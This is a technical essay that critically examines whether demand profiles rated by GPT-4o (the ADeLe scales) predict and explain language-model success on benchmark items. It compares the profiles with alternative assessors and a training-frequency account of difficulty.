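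On new items from familiar tasks, the demand-based forest had an average AUROC of 0.84 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. The fine-tuned Llama ranked items about equally well, but its ECE was 0.04, and the GloVe forest's was 0.03. When Zhou and colleagues held out whole tasks, the demand-based forest had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.02, while the Llama's AUROC was 0.79 and the GloVe forest's was 0.74. When they held out whole benchmarks, the demand-based forest's AUROC fell to 0.75 and its ECE rose to 0.04. The other two assessors' AUROCs fell much more.

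The demand-based forest's advantage over the fine-tuned Llama is therefore small except on new benchmarks. On familiar tasks the forest is only better calibrated, which matters less than better ranking because developers can often correct poor calibration. The calibration plots in the supplement by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Llama was overconfident. It gave half of the 16,108 items a probability above 0.9 of being solved by GPT-4o, while the forest did so for about a third. A developer could use held-out items to recalibrate the Llama's probabilities without changing their order, which would leave its AUROC the same.

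These averages give more weight to models that solved more items, so o1, which solved 84%, counts about eight times as much as Babbage-002, which solved 10%. The weighting makes little difference. In a version of the forest that uses only six of the ratings, the weighted average on held-out benchmarks is 0.742 and the unweighted average is 0.736.

An AUROC of 0.75 means that the assessor gives the failed item the higher probability of success in one out of four pairs of a solved and a failed item. This is too unreliable for a hospital that wants to know whether to trust a particular answer. It may be good enough to send each item to the system most likely to solve it, or to pick out the riskiest tenth of answers for a person to check. People do not seem to be much better at such predictions. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Carlini in which human predictions of GPT-4's performance were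 only slightly better than chance.

Another option is to ask the system how confident it is, but this usually requires running it first, and Zhou and colleagues say the results are no better than an external assessor's.

If the score pools items from several new benchmarks, an assessor can also do well by recognizing which benchmarks are hard. GPT-4o solved 98.9% of the items in Date Arithmetic and 27.2% of those in ChemLLMBench, a set of chemistry tasks, so an assessor that only told the two benchmarks apart would have an AUROC of 0.88 on an equal mixture of them. Scoring each held-out benchmark separately would be a stricter test. The held-out benchmarks also come from the same collection of text-based tests as the training items, mostly in use in 2024, so a company's own documents and questions may differ more from the training items than these benchmarks do.

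### How much depends on the rater

Zhou and colleagues compare their interpretable forest with two much larger, uninterpretable assessors. But the forest relies on GPT-4o's ratings of every item, so part of its advantage could come from GPT-4o's ability to understand the items rather than from the demand scales.

Results in the supplement by Zhou and colleagues help to separate these explanations. With ratings from DeepSeek-V3, another large model, the forest did almost as well as with GPT-4o's, with AUROCs of 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on held-out tasks and 0.74 on held-out benchmarks. With ratings from Llama-3.1-8B, which is about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.80, 0.76 and 0.71. Llama's ratings also agreed less with the human consensus, scoring 0.74 on the agreement index compared with 0.86 for GPT-4o's.

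So the scales work with more than one rater, as long as the rater is capable. On held-out tasks, the forest using the small model's ratings did worse than the fine-tuned Llama, which scored 0.79. Someone choosing between the two methods would have to consider the cost of having a large model rate every item on 18 scales.

GPT-4o was also the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. This is unlikely to be because its ratings reflect its own weaknesses, since it was still the most predictable on these tasks when DeepSeek-V3 or the small Llama did the rating, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.85.

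### Which ratings the predictions need

Zhou and colleagues also trained forests on parts of the demand profile. Three of the 19 ratings cover extraneous dimensions, which can change an item's difficulty without changing the capability it requires: atypicality (how unusual the item is), volume (how long it would take a competent person), and unguessability. The table gives the average AUROC for each set of ratings.

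| Ratings given to the forest | Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| All except the extraneous three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| 11 broad groups | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Extraneous three only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The extraneous dimensions alone predict success fairly well on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that popular benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure, because contamination, length and answer format account for much of a model's success. This is partly right, but an item may take a long time because it requires a lot of reasoning, so volume can predict failure without causing it. In the table, removing all three extraneous dimensions lowers predictive performance by only 0.011 on familiar tasks, because the remaining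 16 ratings contain most of the same information.

The extraneous dimensions also transfer poorly. On held-out benchmarks, their AUROC falls to 0.64 and their ECE rises to 0.09, more than twice that of the full set. The 16 capability and knowledge demands predict much better on these benchmarks, as one would expect if they are closer to the causes of difficulty.

To find the most important ratings, Zhou and colleagues shuffled each rating among the items and measured how much the predictions worsened. The most important was the demand for calibrating known unknowns, which means recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge. The rest of the top six were unguessability, formal-science knowledge, abstraction and learning, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information.

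The ranking identifies ratings that are useful for prediction, but they may not cause failures, so it does not show that models fail mainly because they misjudge their own knowledge. When two ratings usually rise together, the forest may use either, and shuffling one does little harm to its predictions if the other remains. GPT-4o may also tend to give a high level for known unknowns to any item that seems difficult in general.

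On held-out benchmarks, six ratings predict success almost as well as all 19. The six have a slight advantage because Zhou and colleagues chose them using forests trained on items from the whole battery, including the benchmarks they later held out. But the 11 broad groups, which Zhou and colleagues made by merging related scales without using the results, come even closer to the full set's performance. Each group takes the highest level among its scales, so the three kinds of metacognition, for example, become one rating. The full set's extra detail may still help someone diagnose a failure, but it adds almost nothing to predictions on new benchmarks.

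Zhou and colleagues also added ratings to the forest one at a time, starting with the most important. On held-out tasks and benchmarks, predictions stopped improving after about eight ratings. They suggest that the forest may be overfitting, or learning patterns specific to its training items, and that more data could raise this limit. They also warn against dropping the other ratings, because the most useful ones differ between families of models. For example, logical reasoning was the second most important rating for the Llama models but was not in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. A short list chosen for one generation of systems might therefore predict poorly for the next.

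### A single rating of difficulty

In a simpler approach, Zhou and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, then trained a random forest on that single rating. They also tried a version with a detailed rubric for general difficulty.

They compared both with two existing taxonomies. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, has six levels, from knowledge and comprehension up to synthesis and evaluation. Miller and Tang's taxonomy has six categories of work people give language models, such as summarization, technical assistance and information retrieval.

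On familiar tasks, the two taxonomies each had an AUROC of 0.66. On held-out benchmarks, Bloom's fell to 0.58 and Miller and Tang's to 0.56, not much better than guessing. That is understandable, since both classify the kind of thinking or work an item involves, not the amount. Recalling the capital of France and recalling the second mayor of a small town would both count as knowledge in Bloom's taxonomy. These results show that not just any set of GPT-4o ratings predicts success well, but beating the two taxonomies is a low standard for the demand scales.

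The single difficulty rating is a much stronger baseline. Its AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on held-out tasks and 0.70 on held-out benchmarks. (The supplement's captions for the two held-out settings appear to be swapped, since each gives the full demand profile's score for the other setting.) The demand profile's lead shrinks from 0.11 on familiar tasks to 0.05 on held-out benchmarks, where the single rating's improvement over chance (0.50) is about four-fifths that of the profile's 19 ratings.

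Even this lead may overstate the value of separate demands. The difficulty rating has only five possible values, so many pairs of solved and failed items tie, and each tie counts as half in the AUROC. The forest uses 19 ratings, so it can make much finer distinctions. Asking GPT-4o to rate difficulty from 0 to 100, or averaging several of its ratings, would show how much of the lead comes from those finer distinctions.

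The version with a rubric did worse than the one-sentence question, with AUROCs of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.66, so defining difficulty carefully did not by itself improve prediction. Combining Bloom's levels with the difficulty rating raised the AUROC to 0.77 on familiar tasks and 0.75 on held-out tasks but left it at 0.71 on held-out benchmarks.

The demand profile's one clear advantage over the single rating is calibration. On held-out benchmarks, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the single rating. The demand profile would therefore be the better choice for a user who accepts only answers with, for example, at least a 90% predicted chance of being right. It also shows which demands are high, but whether this explains a failure is a separate question from how well the profile predicts one.

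### The drop for reasoning models

Results differ greatly between models, which the averages do not show. The next table, also from results by Zhou and colleagues, compares three assessors on held-out benchmarks: the forest with 11 broad groups of demands, a logistic regression on all 19 ratings, and the forest with a single difficulty rating. The last four models in the table write out a chain of thought before they answer.

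| Model | 11 groups, familiar tasks | 11 groups, held-out benchmarks | Logistic regression, held-out benchmarks | Single rating, held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.870 | 0.816 | 0.814 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.858 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.731 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.808 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| o1-mini | 0.845 | 0.745 | 0.695 | 0.713 |
| o1 | 0.835 | 0.725 | 0.607 | 0.672 |
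| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.799 | 0.682 | 0.640 | 0.667 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.825 | 0.704 | 0.628 | 0.710 |

On familiar tasks, the reasoning models are about as predictable as the others. On new benchmarks, their AUROC falls by 0.10 to 0.12, compared with about 0.04 or 0.05 for the other three models. The demand profiles' advantage over a single difficulty rating also shrinks, and it disappears for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. This matters for using the method now, because models that reason before answering have become common since Zhou and colleagues chose their sample.

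A shortage of failures to learn from cannot fully explain the drop in AUROC. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model solved only 56% of the battery, so its assessor had plenty of failures to learn from, yet the assessor's AUROC fell by 0.12. Llama-3.2-90B solved 65%, and its assessor's AUROC fell by only 0.05.

Logistic regression, like the linear logistic test model, predicts from a weighted sum of the demands, but here each system has its own weights. For GPT-4o and the Llama models in the table, it predicts about as well on new benchmarks as the forest does. How hard items are for these systems therefore seems to follow roughly the same weighted sum across benchmarks.

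For o1, the same method has an AUROC of 0.80 on familiar tasks but only 0.61 on new benchmarks. The weights that fit some benchmarks do not fit others. This may be because a chain of thought makes logical reasoning easy in some types of item but not in others. For instance, o1 might easily solve a level-4 mathematics problem because it can check each step, but struggle with a level-4 puzzle with unfamiliar rules. If so, items at the same level on the logic scale would differ in difficulty for o1 from one benchmark to another, although the scales are supposed to be general.

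Zhou and colleagues list other sources of unpredictability. Models may guess correctly, repeat a memorized answer, or respond differently to two phrasings that have the same demand levels. Reasoning models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Errors by the programs that grade answers and rate demands add noise. For these reasons, Zhou and colleagues think their results understate what demand levels could predict.

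This kind of noise limits how high any AUROC can be, but most of it would also affect familiar tasks, so it does not explain the extra drop on new benchmarks. That drop suggests that the relation between demands and success varies between benchmarks, or that the new benchmarks have demands the 18 scales leave out.

### Predicting from the ability profile by formula

None of these assessors uses the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict success by comparing that profile with the item's demand profile in a formula, which they call an algebraic assessor. For each scale i, it converts the gap between the ability a_i and the demand level d_i into a probability:

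p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i − d_i)))

It then combines the 18 probabilities with g, the chance of guessing, which is (100 − unguessability)/100:

S = [(p_1^r + … + p_18^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

The number r controls how much strengths make up for weaknesses. With r = 1, S is the ordinary average. As r approaches 0, S approaches the geometric mean (the 19th root of the product of the 19 terms), which gives more weight to low values. As r becomes very negative, S approaches the lowest term, so the weakest ability determines the result.

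A simple example in the 2025 version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues can test the formula. A system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues predict failure because the second ability is too low. Subtracting each demand from the matching ability gives gaps of 1, −2, 3 and 2, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The table applies the formula without the guessing term, first to all four scales and then to only the two that the item requires.

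| Rule | All four scales | Only the two with a demand above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (r = 1) | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| r = 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Geometric mean (r = 0) | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When the rules combine all four scales, only the minimum agrees with the prediction of failure. The other rules let the system's surplus on three scales partly compensate for its shortage on the second. This is hard to justify for the first and last scales, where the item demands nothing. Leaving out those two scales is enough to make the geometric mean predict failure.

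With 18 scales, the surplus abilities have even more influence. Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a distilled model with a quantitative reasoning ability of 4.5 and a typical item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that requires level 2. They argue that reducing the ability to 1 would greatly affect the model's performance. This change lowers p for quantitative reasoning from 0.92 to 0.27, but that is only one of 19 terms in the geometric mean, so S would fall by just 6%, for example from 0.90 to 0.84. The formula is therefore inconsistent with their explanation for the same profiles.

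The guessing term causes another problem. For an open-ended question with an unguessability of 100, g is 0, so the geometric mean is also 0 however able the system is, unless the program replaces the zero with a small positive number. With r = 0.25, even a system with p = 1 on every scale gets only 0.81. Someone who knows the answer doesn't need to guess, so a low chance of guessing correctly should not limit their chance of success.

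Despite these faults, the formula ranks items fairly well. Its average AUROC is 0.76 with r = 0.25 and 0.74 with either the geometric mean or the ordinary average. These scores are more comparable to the forest's 0.84 on familiar tasks than to its 0.75 on new benchmarks, because the abilities come from the same battery as the items. Ranking requires only that harder items tend to get lower values of S, even if those values are poor estimates of probability. The average ECE ranges from 0.11 with r = 0.25 to 0.21 with the geometric mean.

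Zhou and colleagues argue that values of r near 0 should work better than the ordinary average because a large shortage on one scale strongly predicts failure. The results give this only modest support, since the geometric mean does no better than the ordinary average in AUROC and worse in ECE. They published results for only three values of r, none negative, so the comparison does not test whether the weakest ability alone determines success.

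The rule used by Prunty and colleagues avoids some of these problems by ignoring scales on which an item demands nothing. It combines the remaining gaps, m_k, into one number:

z = α − (1/τ) × log(average of exp(−τ m_k))

The chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and α raises or lowers it for all items. When τ is near 0, the rule averages the gaps. As τ grows, the result approaches the smallest gap. In the example above, the gaps that count are −2 and 3. With α = 0, the chance of success is 0.62 when τ is near 0, 0.21 when τ = 1, and 0.12 when τ is so large that only the smallest gap matters.

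Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because it worked best for recovering the abilities of 20 simulated agents. On the worst-recovered scale, the correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.76, compared with 0.61 when the rule averaged the gaps. But they simulated each set of results with the same rule they then used to infer the abilities. They acknowledge that this does not show which rule real systems follow. Items with one very high demand and several moderate ones would test that best, because the rules' predictions differ most on them. Such items are uncommon in the ADeLe battery, where high demands tend to occur together.

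## When a demand profile explains difficulty and when it only labels it

A profile can predict that a system will probably fail an item without identifying the reason. Zhou and colleagues claim to do both. The 2025 version of their paper says that comparing a system's abilities with an item's demands allows for causal explanation, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the profiles as "comprehensively explaining" what language models can and cannot do. The claim depends on three premises:

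1. An item's level on a scale measures how much of that capability a solver needs.
2. A system's ability on the scale measures how much of the same capability it has.
3. When an item needs more than the system has, the shortage causes the failure.

Suppose a system with a logical reasoning ability of 3 fails an item that demands level 5 for logical reasoning and level 1 for everything else. If all three premises are true, the system should usually solve a version that lowers the logical reasoning demand to level 1. It should also do much better on the original item after training that raises its logical reasoning ability to 6, but supplying extra facts should make little difference. Zhou and colleagues mention such counterfactuals but don't test them directly, because they run existing models on existing items.

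Without predictions of this kind, "it failed for lack of logical reasoning" only labels the failure after the fact. In a comedy by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. His answer is true in a sense, but a doctor can't use it to predict which other drugs will have the same effect.

### Whether the ratings measure separate demands

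GPT-4o's overall estimate of an item's difficulty might raise its ratings on all 18 scales. Psychologists call this a halo effect. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues list cases where GPT-4o's rating was at least two levels above the consensus of the five human raters. Among 900 ratings, they found none at least two levels below it. In one of the high ratings, GPT-4o put a question about the results of fertilization at level 4 for applied science, a scale that covers fields such as medicine and engineering. The human raters put it at level 0, presumably because fertilization belongs to biology. The question's need for scientific knowledge may have led GPT-4o to raise its rating on the wrong scale as well as the right one.

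Zhou and colleagues misread these cases in their supplement. GPT-4o rated such items as harder than people did, so its correct answer to the fertilization question is, if anything, evidence against its ratings. Zhou and colleagues count the answer in favor of its rating, saying that it had rated such items as easier than people did.

Other results are hard to reconcile with a pure halo effect. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, has a harder subset called Diamond. If GPT-4o were only rating overall hardness, it should rate Diamond higher on every scale. Zhou and colleagues found that Diamond has more items rated high on knowledge but slightly fewer rated high on reasoning. Across the whole battery, demands for everyday knowledge also tend to fall as demands for logical and quantitative reasoning rise.

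Agreement between GPT-4o and people gives only limited support for the ratings, because both can make the same mistake. One question in the supplement describes a celebrity facing media gossip. If she says nothing, the public will believe the rumors, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The question asks which of four statements must then be true. Both the human raters and GPT-4o gave it level 5 for social cognition. By definition, only about 3 in 100,000 people should be able to solve a level-5 item, yet a quarter of people would solve this one by guessing, and the dilemma isn't hard to follow. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) converts rubric levels into expected success rates for the world population. Comparing these rates with people's actual results could reveal inflated levels even where all the raters agree.

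Two scales can also be so closely related that they don't support separate explanations. Zhou and colleagues call scales conceptually redundant if nobody can construct an item that is high on one and low on the other, and they don't think any of their scales are. But two correlations between their scales are above 0.8. Both involve the conceptualization, learning and abstraction scale, which also tends to rise with logical reasoning and metacognition. They argue that the correlations depend on the choice of benchmarks, and that items with only one of two related demands are rare but possible.

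This supports the distinction between the scales but doesn't help explain a particular failure. Suppose a system solves 90% of items that are low in both logic and abstraction, and 30% of items that are high in both. Either demand could be responsible for the drop. Even 20 items high in logic and low in abstraction would help, because the system should solve about 6 of them if only logic matters and about 18 if only abstraction does. If the battery has enough such items, an evaluator could run this analysis on existing results.

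### Whether the curves measure separate abilities

The profiles of several models cross, since large models lead in knowledge and chain-of-thought models lead in reasoning. This suggests that the 18 ratings are not all copies of one impression of hardness, because if they were, every scale should rank the models in roughly the same order. Zhou and colleagues found that on social cognition and identifying relevant information, chain-of-thought models keep solving some items at the highest levels, while the others level off at around 4. But on attention, the curves are steep and similar for all the models.

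A single scale of hardness could not produce these crossings, but a classification by subject could. If the ratings only marked items as mathematics or medicine, a small reasoning model could still lead in mathematics and a large model in medicine. But subject labels do not explain why success within mathematics would fall as the level for logic rises. Evaluators can therefore check whether the ratings do more than label subjects by comparing items at different levels within one subject.

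Several different sets of scales might also predict success about equally well while explaining failures differently. Merging the scales into 11 broad groups hardly affects predictions on new benchmarks, but those groups are a coarser version of the same theory. The taxonomies of Bloom and of Miller and Tang are real rivals, though weak ones. CRAS, an older rubric for test items, would be a closer match. It rates complexity, resources, abstractness, task strategy and response strategy on five levels each. Zhou and colleagues note that it resembles their metacognition and volume scales but don't compare its predictions with theirs.

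The workplace scales of Prunty and colleagues, which include memory and executive control, would make another good comparison. A rater using the ADeLe scales might attribute failure on a long puzzle to volume, while one using the workplace scales might attribute it to memory. Splitting the puzzle into parts should help if the problem is volume, and letting the system keep notes should help if it is memory. If both sets of scales predicted the failure equally well, an evaluator would have to try these remedies to find out which explanation was right.

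### Whether a shortage causes the failure

Evaluators calculate a system's ability from its successes and failures on a set of items. If they then use that ability to explain a failure on one of those items, they are partly restating the failure. The explanation is not circular for a new item, because the ability comes from other items and the demand level comes from the new item's content. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a demand profile as the requirements that a fully competent solver must satisfy, which leaves open whether any particular system will satisfy them.

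GPT-4o rated the items without seeing which ones each system solved, so Zhou and colleagues can't have fitted the ratings to the failures. The forest does learn how much each demand matters only from a system's results, but it also predicts success on benchmarks left out of its training. Still, good predictions don't show that each demand has the effect the theory says it has. If a system happened to solve more items with high demands for social cognition, the forest would learn to predict success from those demands. Its AUROC could improve even though the theory implies the opposite relation.

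Any single result is also easy to accommodate. Zhou and colleagues consider it natural for GPT-4o to fail an item that both GPT-4o and the human raters rated at level 5. When GPT-4o solves such an item, they suggest that both ratings are wrong or that something outside the scales affected the result. When it fails an item whose highest demand is level 3 or below, they suggest that other demands may be close to its ability. One item of this last kind is a question about which post Siim Kallas held after he was Estonia's foreign minister. The accompanying passage gives dates for his two terms as a European commissioner but for none of his Estonian posts, so the item itself may be flawed.

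The theory predicts probabilities, so it has to allow exceptions, but success rates can still refute it. A system whose curve has a slope of 1 should solve about 12% of items that are two levels above its ability. If it solved 50 out of 100 such open-ended items, luck and a few bad ratings would not plausibly explain the result.

### Tests that a label would fail

A construct theory has to make predictions that could turn out false. The table lists five ways to test whether demand profiles make such predictions.

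| Test | What a construct theory needs | Evidence on the ADeLe scales |
|---|---|---|
| Advance prediction | Predictions fixed before the system attempts the items | Ratings made without results predict success on held-out benchmarks |
| Specificity | Changing one demand mainly affects systems that lack the matching ability | Models' profiles differ, but the experiments did not change any demand |
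| Comparison with overall hardness | The profile predicts better than an equally fine single rating | A modest lead over a coarse rating on new benchmarks, and none for one reasoning model |
| Rival causes | Demands predict success among items that are equally long, familiar and guessable | Predictions hold up fairly well without the ratings for these features |
| Refutation | A stated result that would lead the authors to drop a scale or add one | A general hypothesis about new benchmarks, but no threshold for a single scale |

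An experimenter could test specificity by taking natural-science items at level 4 whose other demands are low, adding the necessary facts to each question, and having someone who doesn't know the purpose of the changes rate the new versions. If the natural-science level falls to 1 and the other levels stay the same, then with a slope of 1, the success rate of a model with an ability of 3 should rise by 61 percentage points, from 27% to 88%. The success rate of a model with an ability of 5 should rise by only 25 points, from 73% to 98%. The added facts should do little for a model that fails similar items because it lacks logic. If every model improved by the same amount on both kinds of item, the added facts would have made the questions easier without supporting the claim about natural science.

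Zhou and colleagues offer one testable hypothesis, that assessors predict less well on new benchmarks because the training items cover too few combinations of demands. They suggest that with better coverage, assessors could predict as well on new benchmarks as on familiar tasks. If a large gap remained even with good coverage, the scales would probably be missing something that makes items hard. But they don't specify how much coverage is enough, so someone defending the scales could always ask for more. Fixing the number of items for each combination before collecting results would prevent this.

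### What the profiles say about benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues use demand profiles to check whether benchmarks measure what their designers intended. They judge each benchmark on sensitivity, which requires a wide range of levels for the intended demand, and specificity, which requires low levels of other demands. The Civil Service Examination set is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but according to its profile, solvers also need considerable competence on most of the other scales, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The Reasoning set from LiveBench, another collection of benchmarks, has a similar problem.

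These profiles support the claim that the items require more than logic, but they don't establish that differences in scores reflect anything other than logic. An extra demand affects scores only if some systems have trouble meeting it. Suppose an exam item requires level 3 verbal comprehension. With a slope of 1, a model with a comprehension ability of 6 has a 95% chance of meeting this demand, so its failures will nearly always have other causes. For a model with an ability of 2, the chance is 27%. The same exam could therefore test mainly reading in weak models and mainly logic in strong ones. To check this, evaluators could compare models that have equal logic but unequal comprehension, or rewrite the questions in plainer language and see which models improve.

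Zhou and colleagues say that TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA cover a narrow range of demands in temporal reasoning and may therefore fail to register increasing difficulty. This finding has a different weakness, which is that none of the 18 scales measures temporal reasoning. Putting two events in order clearly requires different things from working out which of twenty overlapping reigns came first, but a rater can record the difference only on related scales such as logic, attention or volume. A narrow range on those scales is some evidence that the items are similar. A scale for temporal reasoning, or a count of the events and intervals in each question, would test the claim more directly.

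The profiles also suggest that some sets are too easy, including TimeQA, TimeDial and Date Arithmetic. The results for Date Arithmetic fit this, since GPT-4o solved nearly all of its items. But a single difficulty rating could have led to the same prediction, so this success isn't evidence for separate scales.

### Whether language models can reason

Researchers disagree about whether language models can reason, with some pointing to high benchmark scores and others to low ones. Zhou and colleagues rated twelve benchmarks used in this dispute. In one of their examples, a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gets nearly everything right on GSM8K, but scores 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. The table gives their ratings for some of the benchmarks.

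| Benchmark | Typical reasoning levels | Other prominent demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP, elementary word problems | About 1 | Few |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Low | Few |
| MATH500, harder mathematics problems | 2 to 3 | Formal-science knowledge |
| GPQA, expert science questions | About 3 | Scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH, easy half | About 3, some 4 | Formal-science knowledge |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Mostly 4 | Formal-science knowledge |
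| USAMO 2025, olympiad proofs | 4 to 5 | Formal-science knowledge, volume, atypicality |

The ratings alone resolve much of the apparent contradiction. GSM8K has no items that require high levels of reasoning, so a perfect score on it can't show whether a model could solve such items. This would be true even if models failed harder benchmarks for some reason other than weak reasoning. But a single difficulty rating would also put SVAMP near the bottom and USAMO near the top. Separate scales are more useful for benchmarks that are hard for other reasons.

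Zhou and colleagues attribute GPQA's difficulty mainly to knowledge. Yet its designers wanted questions that people could not answer just by searching the web, and if they succeeded, a solver needs more than isolated facts. The knowledge scales cover conceptual understanding as well as facts, and it is hard to separate understanding physics from reasoning about it. The claim that GPQA tests knowledge rather than reasoning therefore depends partly on how the rubrics distinguish the two.

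The reanalysis is less convincing where several demands rise together. Between the two halves of OlymMATH, reasoning levels rise clearly, while volume and atypicality rise slightly, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in scores mainly to reasoning. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one part that asks for numerical answers and one that asks for proofs. Models do worse on the proofs, which are also graded more strictly because grading stops at the first flawed step. Reasoning levels are moderately higher for the proofs, but the demands for comprehension, expression and metacognition rise more, and Zhou and colleagues emphasize these. Both explanations are plausible, but they state no rule for dividing a drop in scores among several demands. They could have used the Qwen model's assessor to predict its score on each half of OlymMATH, then compared the predictions with the actual scores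 of 61.8% and 13.3%. A close match would have been much better evidence than an interpretation made after the scores were known.

The evidence is better for USAMO 2025, a set of six problems from the American mathematical olympiad. Only one model in the original study scored above 20%. Expert judges graded the proofs, and their comments mostly concerned logical gaps, unjustified assumptions and a lack of creativity, with fewer complaints about routine algebra. These comments describe what went wrong in the solutions, so they support the high reasoning ratings independently of the scores. Six problems are too few to estimate an ability precisely, but the judges' comments come closer to Embretson's construct representation than a comparison of profiles does.

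The best-known paper in the dispute is *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues (2025) gave models four types of puzzle in gradually increasing sizes. Accuracy eventually collapsed, even for models trained to reason. Zhou and colleagues say the paper treats this collapse as evidence that these models cannot reason. They reply that making the puzzles larger mainly increases volume, while the reasoning levels stay in the middle of the scale.

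The Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, shows how volume alone could cause a collapse. Moving a tower of N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of completing the 127 moves for seven discs. Its chance is 36% for ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, and less than 2% for twelve, which take 4,095. If a model's accuracy fell much faster than this between seven and ten discs, a constant error rate per move could not fully explain the drop. Volume also doesn't explain why the models' written reasoning grew longer with the size of the puzzle only up to the point of collapse, although larger puzzles need more steps.

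Part of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. The logical reasoning scale covers the application of rules, procedures and algorithms. Someone who thinks reasoning well includes following an algorithm for a thousand steps will call the collapse a reasoning failure, even if volume predicts it perfectly. The two sides can at least agree on an experiment, such as giving the model a ten-disc puzzle that is 100 moves from completion.

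River Crossing, another of the puzzles, has high ratings for social cognition, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the need to understand which characters are compatible. An experimenter could replace the characters with letters and give the same restrictions as a list of forbidden pairs. If models failed just as often, the social cognition rating would describe the puzzle's story rather than anything that makes it hard.

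Zhou and colleagues both devised the scales and interpreted the profiles. A co-author who recommends the method in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* warns readers of a likely bias. Another team could check the reanalysis by applying the rubrics to the same benchmarks and predicting the models' scores before seeing them.

Such a check would be especially useful for OMEGA, a suite of mathematics problems with familiar and unfamiliar types. For one group of problems, Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower scores on unfamiliar types to atypicality because the other demands are almost equal. GPT-4o estimated atypicality by judging how likely each problem was to have appeared in sources such as textbooks and websites. It did not search the models' training data, so the explanation depends on how well GPT-4o can guess what those data contain.

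## Cognitive demand or training-data frequency

Rarity may explain much more than the scores on OMEGA. According to a rival account of difficulty, a language model fails an item mainly because it saw little similar text in training, and demand levels predict failure because demanding items also tend to be rare. People write far more about school arithmetic than about olympiad proofs, so both accounts often predict that the same items will be harder.

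In Zhou and colleagues' profiles of mathematics benchmarks, atypicality rises with the reasoning levels. It is low for GSM8K, low to moderate for MATH500, moderate or high for OlymMATH and high for USAMO 2025. The cognitive-demand and training-frequency accounts therefore both predict that models will do worse on each successive benchmark.

The two accounts make different predictions about items that differ in cognitive demand or training-data frequency, but not both. If two items require the same steps but one has much rarer content, the demand account predicts about equal success, while the frequency account predicts more failures on the rarer item. If two items are equally common but one requires more steps, only the demand account predicts a difference.

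### How rarity could make an item hard

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a very large collection of text, and training adjusts the model slightly after each batch of predictions. A fact or procedure that recurs thousands of times therefore affects the finished model more than one that occurs twice. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted from this training process that accuracy would depend on how common the task is, how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text and, to a lesser extent, how probable the input is.

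The effect of the answer's probability is the least obvious, because many tasks have only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second is how common the candidate is in text generally. Suppose a model is decoding a word in a cipher, and the letters favor the correct word over a wrong one by 9 to 1. If the wrong word is 20 times as common in text, the combined odds are 9 to 20, and the correct word has only a 31% chance. If the letters favored the correct word by 1,000 to 1, the odds would be 50 to 1 and its chance 98%. Rarity should therefore matter most when a model is unsure how to interpret the input. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behavior should resemble the results of this calculation, not that models carry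 it out.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

To test the frequency account directly, researchers need to know what text a model was trained on. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used three models from the research group EleutherAI, which had published the 800 gigabytes of text it trained them on. The researchers counted how often each number occurs in that text, then tested the models on addition, multiplication and conversions between units of time.

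The largest model, GPT-J-6B, solved 35.9% of multiplication items when the prompt included two worked examples. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the 10% most common in the training text than when it was among the 10% least common. In a setting where the model solved 88.2% of items, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training text.

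Much of the 77.6-point gap could still come from demand. Small numbers are common in text and easy to multiply. Multiplying 87 by 43 takes several steps, compared with one for 3 by 40. The first numbers in these items ran up to 100, so the most common tenth were probably mainly small. Comparing 24 with 23 mostly avoids this problem because they are almost the same size. When GPT-J multiplied each of them by every number from 1 to 50, its average accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and acknowledge that they may have missed other explanations. A good next step would be to compare many pairs of similar size.

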